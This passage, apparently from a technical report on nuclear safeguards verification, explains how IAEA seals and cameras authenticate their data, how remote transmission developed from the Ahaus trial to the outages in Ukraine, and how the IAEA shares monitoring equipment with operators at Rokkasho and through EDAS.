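Sandia made the same change in stages with its own seal, the Remotely Monitored Sealing Array (RMSA). This battery-powered fiber-optic seal reports by radio to a receiver in the plant. Coram, Hymel and colleagues trace its development in *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption*.

In the first generation, the seal and the IAEA's computer shared a secret, *K*. Let *m* be a record such as "event 57, loop opened, 14:03:20".

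- The seal computes a tag *t* = MAC(*K*, *m*) and sends *m* and *t*. MAC stands for message authentication code, a short value that depends on both the key and the whole record.
- The IAEA computes MAC(*K*, *m*) itself and accepts the record if the result equals *t*.

Checking the tag uses the same key *K* and the same calculation as making it, so anyone who can check a record can also write a false record *m*′ and compute a valid tag for it, MAC(*K*, *m*′).

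Later generations of electronic seals sign with a key pair, as the newer surveillance cameras do. Each seal generates a private key *sk*, which stays inside it, and a public key *pk*, which it can give to anyone.

- The seal computes a signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*) and sends *m* and *s*.
- The IAEA computes Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which gives "valid" or "invalid".

The IAEA can give *pk* to the operator, the host state or another inspectorate without enabling any of them to forge a record.

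| | Shared secret | Key pair |
|---|---|---|
| Who can make a valid record | The seal and everyone who holds *K* | Only the seal, if *sk* has stayed inside it |
| Who can check a record | Everyone who holds *K* | Anyone with *pk* |
| What the IAEA has to trust | That nobody has copied *K* from the seal, from its own computers or while loading it | That nobody has extracted *sk*, and that *pk* belongs to this seal |
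| What the host state has to trust | That the IAEA has not made up records or lost *K* | That the IAEA has no copy of *sk* and has not vouched for a false *pk* |

The difference between a shared secret and a key pair matters most in a dispute. Suppose a log shows that someone opened a store at night, and the host state denies it. With a shared secret, the state can answer that the IAEA wrote the record, or that a thief with the agency's key did, and an outside party cannot tell from the authentication tag who wrote it. With a key pair, the state would have to argue that someone had extracted the private key from the seal or passed off a false public key. Rival states checking one another's data centers would have the same problem with a shared secret, because each could forge the records it was supposed to check.

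The shared secret also creates work. Each first-generation RMSA had one key for authentication and another for encryption, and staff loaded both by hand, once into the seal and once into the IAEA's computer. For 500 seals, staff would have to load 1,000 keys this way, and someone could steal any of them while it was outside the seal.

Coram and colleagues nevertheless give good reasons for starting with shared keys. Shared-key calculations need much less computing power, which matters in a device that must run for years on a battery. They also allow simpler electronics, which are cheaper and easier to examine for hidden functions. An inspectorate that distrusts the manufacturer can take sample devices apart and compare them with the design.

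The power problem eased as processors improved. Hymel's presentation describes an RMSA, presumably a later version, with a separate processor for public-key authentication and a battery life of more than five years. The seal also saves power by signing only a short digital fingerprint of each message. It still uses a shared key for encryption, because public-key encryption of whole messages would be too slow.

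### Who vouches for the public key

A key pair helps only if the IAEA has the right public key. When the second generation of Sandia's seal first connected to the IAEA's computer, it sent its public key over a network that the operator controlled. The operator could intercept that key and substitute its own public key. It could then intercept each record, change it and sign the false version with its own private key. The IAEA would find the signature valid because it would be using the operator's public key to check it.

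Encryption makes this attack much harder, since an operator would need the encryption key to make the substitution unnoticed. But staff still loaded that key from outside, so somebody might have stolen it. The IAEA could also collect each public key by hand in a secure place, but it would have to track a separate key for every seal.

The third generation solves this much as the cameras' certificates do, with a signing authority. This is a device under the IAEA's control that has its own key pair. While the seal is still in a secure place, such as the agency's headquarters, the authority signs its public key:

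*c* = Sign(authority's private key, *pk*)

The seal stores *c* and later sends it with *pk* over the operator's network. The IAEA's computer already has the authority's public key and uses it to check *c*. If *c* is valid, the computer uses *pk* to check the seal's records. The operator can still replace *pk* on the way, but cannot produce a valid *c* for the new key. The seal can check the IAEA's computer in the same way before accepting commands from it.

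The IAEA now has only the authority's key pair to guard closely, but anyone who obtained the private key could vouch for any number of false seals. The host state also has to accept that the IAEA itself could do this. That may be tolerable when the verifier is an international agency, but two rival states monitoring each other would first have to agree on who controls the authority.

All of this assumes that the private key stays in the seal. Like the camera, the seal destroys its keys if it detects an intrusion, but it then switches to a default key. It can still send messages, and the IAEA can tell from the default key that someone may have tampered with the device.

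### Keys that have to last for years

In the fourth generation, the seal and the IAEA can replace the encryption key over the network at any time. The seal generates a temporary key pair, signs the temporary public key with its permanent private key, and sends the signed public key to the IAEA. The IAEA's computer checks the signature, creates half of a new encryption key, encrypts that half with the temporary public key, and sends it back. They repeat the process in the other direction for the second half, then discard the temporary keys.

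Discarding the temporary keys protects old data. If an adversary recorded all the encrypted traffic for years and then extracted the seal's permanent private key, they still could not decrypt the recordings without the discarded keys.

The permanent signing key is harder to replace. The seal can generate a new key pair, but the authority then has to sign the new public key through a secure channel. This might mean swapping the seal and bringing the old one back to headquarters. The seal could instead sign its new key with the old one, but this is safe only while the old key is secret, so the IAEA would have to replace the key before it had reason to suspect a compromise.

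Someone who breaks a signing key cannot change the copies of records that the IAEA already holds, but could replace records still at the plant before they reach the agency. Frequent collection therefore limits how much evidence one broken key can compromise.

How long a key stays safe depends on its size and on how fast attacks improve. Coram and colleagues wrote in 2014 that, with a reasonable key size, even the most powerful computers would need decades to work out a private key from its public key. They cited a 2009 analysis by Bos, Kaihara and colleagues of 1024-bit keys for RSA, a common public-key method, and 160-bit keys for elliptic-curve cryptography, a newer one.

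A 1024-bit RSA key is no longer safe for a safeguards seal, where the adversary is a state. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who can factor that product can work out the private key. Researchers factored an 829-bit product in 2020. The US standards institute NIST stopped allowing government agencies to sign with 1024-bit RSA keys after 2013.

The RMSA in Hymel's presentation uses 233-bit elliptic-curve signatures, which progress in factoring does not weaken. By the usual estimates, a key of that size is about as strong as a 2048-bit RSA key. A sufficiently large quantum computer would break both.

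Safeguards seals also stay in service for decades. VACOSS dates from the 1970s, and the IAEA began to retire it only in 2006. Sandia assessed EOSS for vulnerabilities in the late 1990s, and the IAEA was still replacing it in 2025. By then NIST had withdrawn its specification for Triple DES, the cipher in EOSS. The cipher's best-known weakness appears when it encrypts very large amounts of data, and a seal produces little, so the withdrawal does not mean that anyone can forge an EOSS log. But a designer choosing an algorithm today should assume that it may have to withstand attack for more than 25 years, or build the seal so that the IAEA can change the algorithm in the field.

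### Doubts about seals

Roger Johnston, who studied seals at Los Alamos National Laboratory, concluded that many are far easier to defeat than their users believe. Smartt and Gastelum add that newer technology could help adversaries attack both seals and enclosures, and that research on enclosures has lagged behind research on seals.

Like a camera, a seal has to pass a vulnerability assessment before the IAEA will deploy it. *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems* explains that seals take so long to develop, and cost the agency and its member states so much, that a late failure can add heavy expense or end the project. That risk is a good reason to look for weaknesses during design, when changes are cheap. It also puts pressure on everyone involved to find that a nearly finished seal is good enough.

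The newer seals address some of the old weaknesses. Adversaries have had half a century to study the metal cup, and what they learned is less useful against its replacement, the FVPS. Comparing photographs of etched patterns also depends less on an examiner's impression than handling a piece of metal does. The electronic seals use a key pair, so the IAEA does not need to keep a copy of the signing secret on its computers, where an attacker could steal it without touching the seal.

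To make tampering harder to miss, Sandia researchers built a prototype seal from colored beads soaked in L-DOPA, a chemical that reacts with oxygen to form a brown pigment. If someone damages the seal, air gets in and a stain spreads from the spot, usually becoming easy to see within a day. The reaction cannot be reversed. The team worked from the IAEA's published requirements, but the agency had already chosen the FVPS and is not a customer.

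## Remote data transmission, from the Ahaus trial to wartime Ukraine

Signed records can safely cross a network that the host state controls, but in the early 1990s the IAEA still rarely sent data this way. Inspectors traveled to the plant, copied the data onto disks and took the disks away.

In *Continuous Remote Unattended Monitoring for Safeguards Data Collection Systems*, Klosterbuer, Halbig and colleagues (1994) describe the use of 40 unattended monitoring systems that their group at Los Alamos had helped to develop. At the Darlington reactors in Canada, detectors inside the containment registered fuel bundles leaving the core, and inspectors collected the data every 90 days. At a plutonium fuel plant in Japan, inspectors collected data every 30 days.

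These instruments produced little data. The 28 systems that only had to show when fuel moved had recorded about 9 gigabytes in a combined 77 years of operation, or roughly a third of a megabyte per system per day. A telephone modem of the time could have sent that in a few minutes. Klosterbuer and colleagues were more concerned with the agency's need to verify that the data came from the instrument and that none were missing. A signature can confirm where the data came from, but an operator who cannot forge a record may still be able to stop it from arriving.

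### The trial at Ahaus

The trial took place at a commercial dry store for spent fuel in Ahaus, in northwestern Germany. It was an easy place to start because the casks are closed, heavy and seldom moved. The federal research ministry commissioned the trial from the Jülich research center, where the VACOSS seal originated. Sandia National Laboratories took part, and *International Remote Monitoring Project German Field Trial Plan* also mentions the German fuel-cycle industry, whose buildings and business data were involved.

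The aim of the trial was to find out whether the IAEA could inspect less often without losing effectiveness. The systems under consideration combined digital cameras, electronic seals and radiation monitors. *German Remote Monitoring Field Test First Results* (1996) lists the technical questions as whether the data would arrive authentic and confidential, and how reliable the transmission and the removable storage would be. The team also studied the much simpler method of mailing the data to the agency on a disk or card. If the records are signed and encrypted, it matters little who mails them, so this method saves an inspector's trip without requiring a permanent connection to the plant.

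The trial's other questions were about the release of data, including when the host would allow it. The first results appeared in 1996 and fuller ones in 1998.

Ahaus was part of a larger program, the International Remote Monitoring Project, which put demonstration systems in nuclear facilities in several countries. *Remote monitoring in international safeguards* reports few problems with the early installations. Dupree (1997), in *Remote Monitoring Operational Experience*, reviewed the trials run with the US Department of Energy after many thousands of hours of operation. In virtually all cases the components had worked as intended and the data had arrived. Dupree also compared sensor-triggered cameras with cameras that took pictures at fixed intervals, and found that the triggered cameras had recorded every relevant operation.

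The equipment performed well, though the hosts had volunteered and wanted the trials to succeed. The comparison shows that the triggers responded to normal work at the plants, but not how they would perform against a crew trying to move a cask without setting them off.

### What host states wanted in return

The technical results left open whether states would allow remote transmission. Fischer, Richter and Lauppe wrote in *Improvement of Safeguards by Remote Data Transmission and Evaluation of Satellite Data* that it raised political questions above all. *Remote monitoring for international safeguards*, a 1997 Sandia paper, describes moving data out of a facility or across a border as one of the most important potential constraints on remote monitoring.

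A state may accept a camera without accepting a live connection from it to another country. When inspectors collect the pictures on site, the state knows when the data leave and who has them. With a permanent link, data about the plant leave every day over a line that others might tap. Article 14 of the 1997 model additional protocol requires the state to permit and protect the IAEA's communications, including unattended transmission from its instruments. The agency may use satellite links in consultation with the state, and transmission must take account of the state's need to protect commercially sensitive information. Either side can ask to have the details written into the subsidiary arrangements. If a state has no additional protocol, the agency has to negotiate remote transmission under its older safeguards agreement.

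Encryption addresses part of the worry by keeping outsiders from reading the data, but the IAEA still learns what is happening in the plant, possibly within hours. Timely pictures of a cask leaving a store could help someone planning to attack the transport, and could also reveal how fast a plant is working. This helps explain why the Ahaus researchers treated the timing of release as a separate question.

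The agency often doesn't need data immediately. It aims to detect a diversion of spent fuel within about three months, so it could accept week-old data and still have plenty of time to review them. The delay and the review time together must stay well within the detection goal. For fresh plutonium the goal is one month, which leaves less time for both.

States also wanted fewer inspections. The IAEA's *Overview IAEA Remote Monitoring Activities* (1996) says the trials were meant to determine how far the agency could reduce or change its existing practices. In *Information Security Implementations for Remote Monitoring*, Nilsen (1997) lists the advantages of remote monitoring for the operator of a nuclear store: foreign inspectors come less often, hosting them costs less, and staff receive less radiation. The store also stays locked for longer, because each inspection requires staff to open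 doors and move concrete blocks that protect the material against theft.

Dupree thought that openness, including some form of short-notice inspection, would probably be a prerequisite for remote monitoring in any state. An operator that knows nobody will come for a year has a year to arrange a false scene and dismantle it, which is much riskier if an inspector may arrive at short notice. The state would therefore receive fewer visits but could no longer predict when they would happen.

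Nilsen's paper also describes a security measure that made complete delivery harder. To pass monitoring data to an isolated, classified network with no possibility of secrets leaking back, his team built an optical link with only transmitters at one end and only receivers at the other. Because data could flow only one way, the sending computer could not confirm that a file had arrived intact, and the receiver could not request it again. A host that insisted on a strictly one-way link out of its plant would give the verifier the same problem.

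### Mochovce and the satellite links

By 2005 the IAEA had been using telephone lines and the internet for remote monitoring for about a decade. It found them unreliable in countries with poor infrastructure and poorly suited to large amounts of data. In April 2005 it began a trial at the Mochovce nuclear power plant in Slovakia, using a satellite system developed with support from the European Space Agency (ESA).

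The cameras photographed the spent-fuel pool and the reactor core every five minutes. The IAEA downloaded the encrypted and authenticated pictures every day, together with data from electronic seals. Previously, inspectors had traveled to the plant every three months to collect the pictures. ESA's *Security at nuclear plant improved by satellite telecommunications* (2005) describes a planned three-month trial with one terminal at the plant and another at the IAEA's premises in Vienna. At first the satellite link only supplemented the plant's telephone lines. ESA (2005) gives the system's speed as up to 2 megabits per second or more, with an antenna about a meter across.

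Nobody needed such a link for one camera on a normal day. Figures that the IAEA published three years later imply that an average picture in its remote network took up no more than about 13 kilobytes. At that size, ignoring transmission overhead, one camera at five-minute intervals would have needed the following times:

| | One day | 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 288 | 25,920 |
| Data | 3.7 megabytes | 337 megabytes |
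| Telephone modem, 56 kilobits per second | 9 minutes | 13 hours |
| Satellite link, 2 megabits per second | 15 seconds | 22 minutes |

A telephone line could therefore carry a day's pictures from a dozen cameras in less than two hours. After a 90-day interruption, sending the backlog from all twelve would take almost a week.

ESA later called the trials successful. By then, the IAEA had begun to consider satellites for the more than 100 surveillance systems it operated in 13 countries. Satellites appealed mainly because the agency would not have to rely on the host country's infrastructure. But a satellite terminal still stands on the host's land and uses its electricity, so the host can cut the connection.

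A larger pilot followed in March 2008, with terminals planned for Hungary, Brazil, Armenia and Chornobyl in Ukraine. It was to run for six months and cost €400,000, paid by ESA. IAEA's *Nuclear Monitoring Extends Reach Through the Skies* also reports that the agency's data center was then downloading data from over 140 locations. The agency's 340 remotely connected cameras produced 150,000 pictures a day, or about one every three minutes per camera, and all remote traffic totaled at most two gigabytes a day.

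Virtual private networks were another option besides satellites. They are encrypted tunnels through an ordinary network such as the internet, so it matters less who owns the cable. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Standardization and Integration of Unattended and Remote Monitoring Systems* summarizes a 2002 workshop whose participants already thought the IAEA would probably adopt them.

### From the instrument to headquarters

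Each instrument now makes a record, signs it (in the newer cameras, inside the sealed housing) and keeps a copy. Collection equipment elsewhere in the plant gathers records from several instruments. An encrypted link then carries the records to Vienna or one of the agency's regional offices for review.

The collection stage has changed most. *Remote Monitoring Communications Server RMCS* (1998) describes a server that the IAEA designed with the company Aquila after the first field trials and the United Nations' monitoring in Iraq. It could store large amounts of data from many kinds of sensors and send them over whatever communication links a site had. A breakdown in such a server can cut off every instrument that sends data through it. The IAEA now retrieves data directly from cameras and radiation sensors as far as it can.

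Transmission is also getting faster where the IAEA needs it. For the deep repository Finland is building for spent fuel, the agency is developing a system to analyze data in near real time. Once a canister is underground and the tunnel is filled, inspectors cannot count its contents again, so they have to resolve any doubts about them before then.

### Local copies and state-of-health data

Because the instrument keeps its own copy of the data, a broken link only delays transmission. The draft guidelines discussed at Brookhaven called for enough storage for 100 days, slightly more than the usual 90 days between visits. Participants also wanted inspectors to be able to take data from the individual instruments if the collecting computer failed. One suggested that instruments store records in a form that nobody could edit.

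Power was a harder problem than storage. The guidelines called for batteries that would last at least three hours under reduced operation, and the IAEA wanted the computers to begin an orderly shutdown as soon as the plant's power failed. Such a system protects the data it has already recorded but collects little during a long blackout. The batteries inside individual cameras and seals therefore matter more for continuity of knowledge than those in the collecting computer.

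If parts of a system are out of action for a long time, their clocks may also drift apart. When the data arrive, a seal might seem to have opened ten minutes before the camera shows anyone near it. The participants compared the merits of using a trusted time source and letting a clock drift.

When data stop arriving, a verifier first needs to know whether the instrument is still working, which state-of-health data may show but pictures cannot. Suppose a camera's record has a two-day gap. Its state-of-health log might show that outside power failed, that the battery ran down over the next day, and that the camera restarted when power returned. The inspector would then know how long the gap lasted and what to check against the plant's own power records. If the log instead showed a healthy battery and a triggered tamper sensor, the gap would be more suspicious. A documented power failure doesn't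 prove innocence, because an operator can switch off the power on purpose.

State-of-health data also let the agency repair equipment before it fails. At Darlington in the early 1990s, a separate "watchdog" processor supervised the computers that collected the radiation data and sent messages to the agency's regional office when something went wrong. The measurements themselves were still held for up to 90 days until an inspector came. A host that objects to sending pictures immediately might accept sending state-of-health data immediately and holding the pictures for an inspector, since a battery voltage reveals little about what the plant is doing.

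But an operator who learns from a fault report that a camera has failed knows when nobody is watching. The Brookhaven participants debated how to keep outsiders from learning a device's operating state, so fault reports need encryption as much as pictures do. By 2002 the growing number of remote systems had also made the volume and variety of these reports a problem, and the workshop concluded that the agency urgently needed a standard format for them.

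### Lost links in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine tested remote data transmission in conditions that the trials had not included. Remote monitoring was already well established there. In early 2022, the IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023* listed both Chornobyl and remote data transmission among 26 plans that needed outside support.

Russian forces occupied the Chornobyl site on February 24, 2022, and the Zaporizhzhya nuclear power plant on March 4. On March 8 the IAEA announced that it had stopped receiving data from its monitoring systems at Chornobyl. The next day it reported the same about Zaporizhzhya. Data continued to arrive from Ukraine's three other nuclear power plants.

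The agency did not immediately know why the two links had failed, because a damaged cable, a power cut, a failed telephone network and a deliberate disconnection all look the same from Vienna. Chornobyl lost its outside electricity supply for several days starting on March 9, but the IAEA had already announced the loss of data by then, so the blackout cannot have been the original cause.

The Zaporizhzhya link came back within days, but Chornobyl's stayed down much longer. Russian troops left Chornobyl at the end of March, and transmission resumed after an IAEA mission went there in late April, partly to repair the remote monitoring. At Zaporizhzhya, which was still occupied, the link failed again on May 30. The agency and the Ukrainian operator restored it on June 12, but it was down again for several days around the end of that month.

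These failures did not necessarily stop the instruments. The interruptions lasted two weeks at Zaporizhzhya and about seven weeks at Chornobyl, both far less than the 100 days of storage in the old guidelines, so a camera with power could have kept every picture until the link returned or a technician arrived. But if the power was out for longer than the camera's battery lasted, there would be a gap that no later transmission could fill. The agency could find out which had happened only by retrieving each instrument's records and checking their times and state-of-health data.

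During the interruptions, the IAEA could not confirm from its own instruments that the fuel at the two sites was where it should be. A complete record received later could show whether it had been, for the areas the instruments covered, but too late to warn anyone. The agency said in 2022 that it had found no indication of a proliferation concern in Ukraine. It based this on all the information it had, so the statement does not establish that every camera recorded without a break.

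Remote data let the agency rely on an earlier inventory count for longer, but it still has to verify the inventory in person from time to time. Its staff first reached occupied Zaporizhzhya on September 1, almost six months after the takeover.

The rules on consent had not been written for occupation. Ukraine had agreed to the transmission and still wanted it, but it no longer controlled the building or all of the communications. Cryptography prevents whoever holds the site from forging the data, whether or not they signed an agreement, but it cannot stop them from cutting the connection. Iran's case was a different kind of dispute, because the host state itself withheld recordings. *Nukleare Safeguards in Krisensituationen*, a later study by Bandarra, Niemeyer and Göttsche, examines three scenarios in which inspectors have only limited access to interim stores for spent fuel. It covers data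 sampling and formal and informal personal networks, which matter when someone has to be persuaded to restart a server.

The IAEA continued to use remote monitoring after these failures. It relies on unattended monitoring with remote transmission at Ukraine's new centralized dry store on the Chornobyl site, which takes spent fuel from the Rivne, Khmelnytskyy and South Ukraine power plants. Shipments to the store, suspended in 2022 because of the war, had resumed by mid-2025. The IAEA also planned such equipment for the structure that encloses Chornobyl's destroyed reactor, with the supporting infrastructure due in 2026. The agency says its investment in these systems has been vital to maintaining continuity of knowledge where inspectors could not easily go, particularly in Ukraine.

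### What 99.9 percent availability means

The IAEA's availability figure of over 99.9 percent, for July 2024 to June 2025, is one minus the ratio of failures to uses. Engineers often use "availability" to mean the share of time a system is working, in which case 99.9 percent would mean about nine hours of downtime a year. Under the IAEA's definition, a camera failure counts once whether it lasts ten minutes or two months.

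The meaning of the 0.1 percent figure also depends on what the agency counts as a use, which the definition leaves open. For the 1,359 cameras it had at the end of 2024, 0.1 percent would be one or two failures a year if each camera counted as one use a year, and almost 500 if each day of a camera's operation counted as a use. Either would be a good record, but the difference would matter to someone planning how often inspectors will have to recount a pond.

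The definition also does not specify whether a camera has failed if it keeps recording normally while its data link is down. Such a camera preserves continuity of knowledge if the data are recovered later, but during the outage it is no more useful for timely detection than a failed one. A worldwide average can also hide failures concentrated at one site, where several instruments are supposed to back each other up.

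The IAEA attributes the result to redundancy, modular design and preventive maintenance. Redundancy improves the reliability of a system more than that of its parts. If one of two mirrored drives fails and the other takes over, the system has not failed. Counting only system failures is sensible because the evidence survives, but the resulting figure is a poor guide to how often a technician has to visit.

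Inspectors could be much less confident in earlier equipment. They had to process the film from film cameras before they could review it, so they might not learn of a failure until weeks of pictures were missing. To keep the later video system reliable, the IAEA set up a special working group with Sandia and planned in advance how to supply and exchange units in the field. When digital cameras were about to replace video, Nuclear Engineering International still listed better reliability only as a hope.

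Even in 2002 the Brookhaven participants disagreed about a requirement that equipment pass accelerated tests equivalent to ten years of use. Some thought ten years was too long, because manufacturers often supported their products for only five to seven. At the time, the computers that collected the data ran Windows NT 4.0, which Microsoft had already stopped supporting.

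## Equipment shared with plant operators and host states

Most of the instruments described so far belong to the IAEA, which decides who may open them and who sees their data. In large automated plants, the agency also depends on joint-use equipment, whose hardware or data it shares with the operator, the host state or a regional inspectorate. Sharing saves money and space, but it gives the party under inspection some influence over the evidence. A verifier in a data center would have the same problem, because the operator already runs its own sensors and keeps logs.

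### Why large plants push the IAEA toward sharing

The hardest case so far is the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in northern Japan. A reprocessing plant cuts up spent fuel, dissolves it in acid and separates the plutonium and uranium. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) gives Rokkasho's planned capacity as 800 tonnes of fuel a year. The largest plants the IAEA had inspected continuously before Rokkasho were Tokai, also in Japan, which could process about 100 tonnes a year, and Karlsruhe, in Germany, which could process about 30.

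Spent fuel is roughly 1 percent plutonium, so Rokkasho at full capacity would separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, or 1,000 significant quantities. A measurement error of 0.1 percent would equal one significant quantity. According to Ehinger and Johnson, it was always clear that measurements alone could not reliably detect a loss of that size. The agency therefore also checks whether the plant is operating as declared, for example by following each transfer of liquid from one tank to the next. These checks require data from many points in the process.

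Those points are hard to reach because the tanks and pipes sit in shielded cells that nobody can enter once the plant is running. There is often no room for a second set of instruments, and adding equipment later is also difficult. At Tokai, the IAEA found it nearly impossible to install data cables in a finished plant.

Tolk and Zendel call sharing equipment the only viable way for the IAEA to meet its goals at such plants. They say it also lowers costs, provides data that the IAEA could not obtain with its own equipment, disturbs the operator less and reduces radiation doses for inspectors and technicians. A forum of more than 50 experts, which met from 1988 to 1992 to prepare for Rokkasho, preferred independent instruments but thought that the IAEA would sometimes have to use the operator's, with proper authentication.

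At Karlsruhe the agency had used the operator's data without authenticating it. The plant's instruments drew their readings on paper strips, and inspectors copied down the events for 25 tanks by hand. Ehinger and Johnson point out that faking a transfer would have taken great effort, because the operator would have had to coordinate false traces on several recorders. In a digital plant, one program could change all the records at once.

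### What the parties share at Rokkasho

Rokkasho has more than 50 measuring or monitoring systems and about 70 camera systems. The IAEA shares most of them with the Japanese state inspectorate, and some also with the operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL).

| Equipment | Who uses it |
|---|---|
| 18 cameras and 16 radiation detectors for arriving spent fuel | IAEA and Japan |
| High-accuracy pressure gauges on 12 key tanks | IAEA and Japan |
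| Signals from the operator's instruments on 80 other vessels | IAEA, Japan and JNFL |
| 142 neutron detectors on glove boxes that hold plutonium powder | IAEA, Japan and JNFL |
| Automatic sampling system, owned by JNFL | IAEA, Japan and JNFL |
| Scale and radiation detector for bottles of uranium product | IAEA alone |

The tank gauges show how much sharing can vary. Each tank has thin tubes that release air bubbles into the liquid. The pressure needed to push air out of a tube at depth *h* is *p* = *ρgh*, where *ρ* is the density of the liquid and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The pressure difference between two tubes that end a known vertical distance apart gives the density, which is then used to calculate the depth.

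To convert depth into volume, JNFL calibrated each tank by adding known amounts of liquid. The IAEA judged that just under 100 of the plant's hundreds of tanks mattered for safeguards. It accepted JNFL's calibration data for the less important ones and had inspectors watch three full calibration runs on the most important ones.

On the 12 key tanks, the two inspectorates connect their own pressure gauges to the tubes. These gauges measured volume to within 0.05 percent during commissioning. On the 80 other vessels, the inspectorates split the electrical signal from the operator's gauge, sending one branch to the plant's control system and the other to an inspectorate cabinet. If JNFL altered its gauge on one of these vessels, both branches would carry the same false reading.

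The IAEA compares data from connected tanks. If 500 liters leave one tank, 500 liters should arrive in the next, and software raises an alarm if the volumes differ. An operator would have to falsify several readings consistently to avoid an alarm. Inspectors can also test a line with a portable pressure gauge or take samples at short notice.

The samples travel through the operator's equipment. A machine sends a small container with an empty vial through a pneumatic tube at about 20 meters per second to one of 23 sampling benches. A needle fills the vial, and the container continues to a laboratory on the site. The inspectorates placed their own detectors along the tubes to record the route and travel time, which would reveal any detour or delay. The IAEA and the Japanese inspectorate also share the laboratory, so they ship fewer samples to Austria.

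All this cost more than the planners had expected. Most of the systems were designed with few authentication features, and adding them later raised the cost significantly. The parties had intended to share one system for measuring waste drums, but the inspectorates could not justify the expense of authenticating it and used a portable detector instead. Ehinger and Johnson conclude that owning and controlling the monitoring equipment from the start might have been cheaper for the IAEA. They recommend independent systems wherever possible, but accept that lack of space will always force some sharing.

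These arrangements have not yet been tested in full production at Rokkasho. The equipment has handled real material during commissioning, but nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026) reports that JNFL has repeatedly postponed the plant's completion.

### Three owners at the fuel plant next door

JNFL is building a second plant, J-MOX, on the same site. It will turn plutonium and uranium powder from Rokkasho into mixed-oxide (MOX) reactor fuel and will be able to process up to 130 tonnes a year. The process will be fully automated. *J-MOX Project* (Chew, Emmer and colleagues, 2024) describes plans for more than 20 unattended radiation-measuring systems and more than 50 cameras.

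The IAEA, the Japanese inspectorate and JNFL will each own and maintain some of this equipment, and each hires its own suppliers. They use standard components and software so that the systems work together. Since 2006 a joint committee has reviewed the requirements, designs, test results and maintenance plans for shared equipment, and it must approve each stage before the next begins. This staged review is a response to problems at Rokkasho, where the IAEA did not know at first what it would need and JNFL's contracts made the design hard to change.

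JNFL has hired Los Alamos National Laboratory to develop a system that will measure how much plutonium remains in the plant's glove boxes. Because the system belongs to the operator, the IAEA has to work out how to split the signals securely and authenticate its own copy. This is one of the hardest problems with shared equipment, and it is still unsolved. The agency has asked the US support program to help find a cheaper way to do this without losing control of the detectors' authentication.

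The project also relies on people moving between the parties. In January 2024 a Japanese expert who had worked on J-MOX at JNFL joined the IAEA's team at no cost to the agency. He explains technical drawings and helps the two sides understand each other. That makes the work easier, but a former employee of the operator is now helping to review the equipment that will check the operator. Two rival states would probably not accept this arrangement.

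JNFL began construction in 2010 and planned to finish in 2012, but stopped after the Fukushima accident and restarted only in 2022. In August 2024 Japan told the IAEA that it expected the main building to be complete by the end of March 2028. Chew and colleagues warn that delays can leave equipment aging in storage and software out of date before the plant opens. The IAEA can send the cameras to other plants in the meantime.

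### The Enhanced Data Authentication System

Sandia and the European Commission developed the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS), a general method for copying an operator's signal. It uses a small junction box that the inspectorate installs in the cable between the operator's instrument and computer, preferably close to the instrument.

*Enhanced Data Authentication System*, by Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues, starts with what each side needed. Inspectors wanted a complete and identical copy of the data passing in both directions, with proof of its origin. Operators wanted assurance that the device could never delay or change their own signal, even if the device failed, and they wanted to be able to bypass it at any time.

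The box works as follows:

1. The operator's signal passes straight through the box along unbroken conductors.
2. A receiver listens to the signal through protective resistors. If the receiver fails, they keep the fault away from the operator's line.
3. An isolator passes the data on in one direction only, so the inspectorate cannot send commands to the operator's instrument.
4. A small computer groups the data into packets, and adds the time and the identity of the box. It then signs and encrypts each packet and sends it to the inspectorate's computer.

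The box copies the data without interpreting it. If the operator had secretly agreed to read "on" as "off" and vice versa, the box would still copy the signals unchanged, so the inspectorate has to establish separately what they mean.

The needs of the operator and the inspectorate can also conflict. Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues' *Testing the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)* explains that the EDAS box might occasionally misread a bit because its clock runs independently of the instrument's. Computers often fix such errors by requesting the data again, but EDAS is not allowed to transmit on the operator's line. The error could change the last digit of a weight, which would hardly matter, or a letter in a barcode, which could identify the wrong container. The developers never saw the error in months of testing, but they expected an operator and an inspectorate to negotiate how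 to deal with it.

The prototypes passed every laboratory test, and the team then tried them at the Springfields fuel plant in the United Kingdom from March to November 2015. One prototype copied data from a barcode reader and the other from a scale as cylinders of uranium hexafluoride entered and left the plant.

The developers and the operator agreed to connect the second box after the weighing terminal. The scale sent its readings to this terminal continuously, but the terminal passed on a weight only when the plant's computer requested one. EDAS therefore signed what the terminal sent, and its signature could not reveal an alteration inside the terminal or a weighing that the plant's computer had never requested.

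The inspectorate can learn a lot about a plant from even two simple instruments. Suppose a cylinder weighs 2,900 kilograms at one scan and 640 kilograms ten days later. The inspectorate can infer that it arrived full and that the plant removed 2,260 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride. After tracking many cylinders, it could estimate the plant's output and how long each cylinder stays. The developers recognized that an operator might consider such totals sensitive even if it did not mind sharing the individual readings.

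The field trial exposed weaknesses that the laboratory tests had missed. Hymel and Thomas (2016), in *EDAS Technology and Commercialization*, report that the clock reset whenever the box lost power. The box could not detect whether someone had unplugged the operator's cable or was sending data over its unused wires. It also lacked a tamper-indicating enclosure for its keys.

The next version has a battery-backed clock that should drift by less than three minutes a year, and it detects disconnected cables and activity on unused wires. It also uses the tamper protection from Sandia's electronic seal and can destroy its keys in about 50 microseconds. According to the developers, these changes raised the cost of parts from roughly $270 to $370 per box in batches of ten. The new version was still a prototype in December 2016, when Sandia was talking to possible manufacturers.

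*Function and Purpose of EDAS in a Safeguards Context* (Thomas, 2016) presents the system as a supplement to independent instruments, not a replacement. It suits old plants, as well as cranes and scales where a second instrument would not fit. Two inspectorates could also use it to share one instrument.

### The rules for joint use

Before sharing an instrument, the IAEA and its partner negotiate a joint use arrangement, which sets out who may handle the equipment, who maintains it and who receives the data. The Deputy Director General who heads the safeguards department must approve each arrangement. The internal policy that Tolk and colleagues cite took effect in April 2006, about fifteen years after the IAEA set up its project office for Rokkasho.

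A device for joint use must already have passed the IAEA's normal vulnerability assessment. It also requires a second analysis of the system as the parties will use it, because sharing can create new weaknesses. For example, a detector may be secure while only the IAEA sees its data, but an operator who receives live readings could test different shielding and learn what the detector misses.

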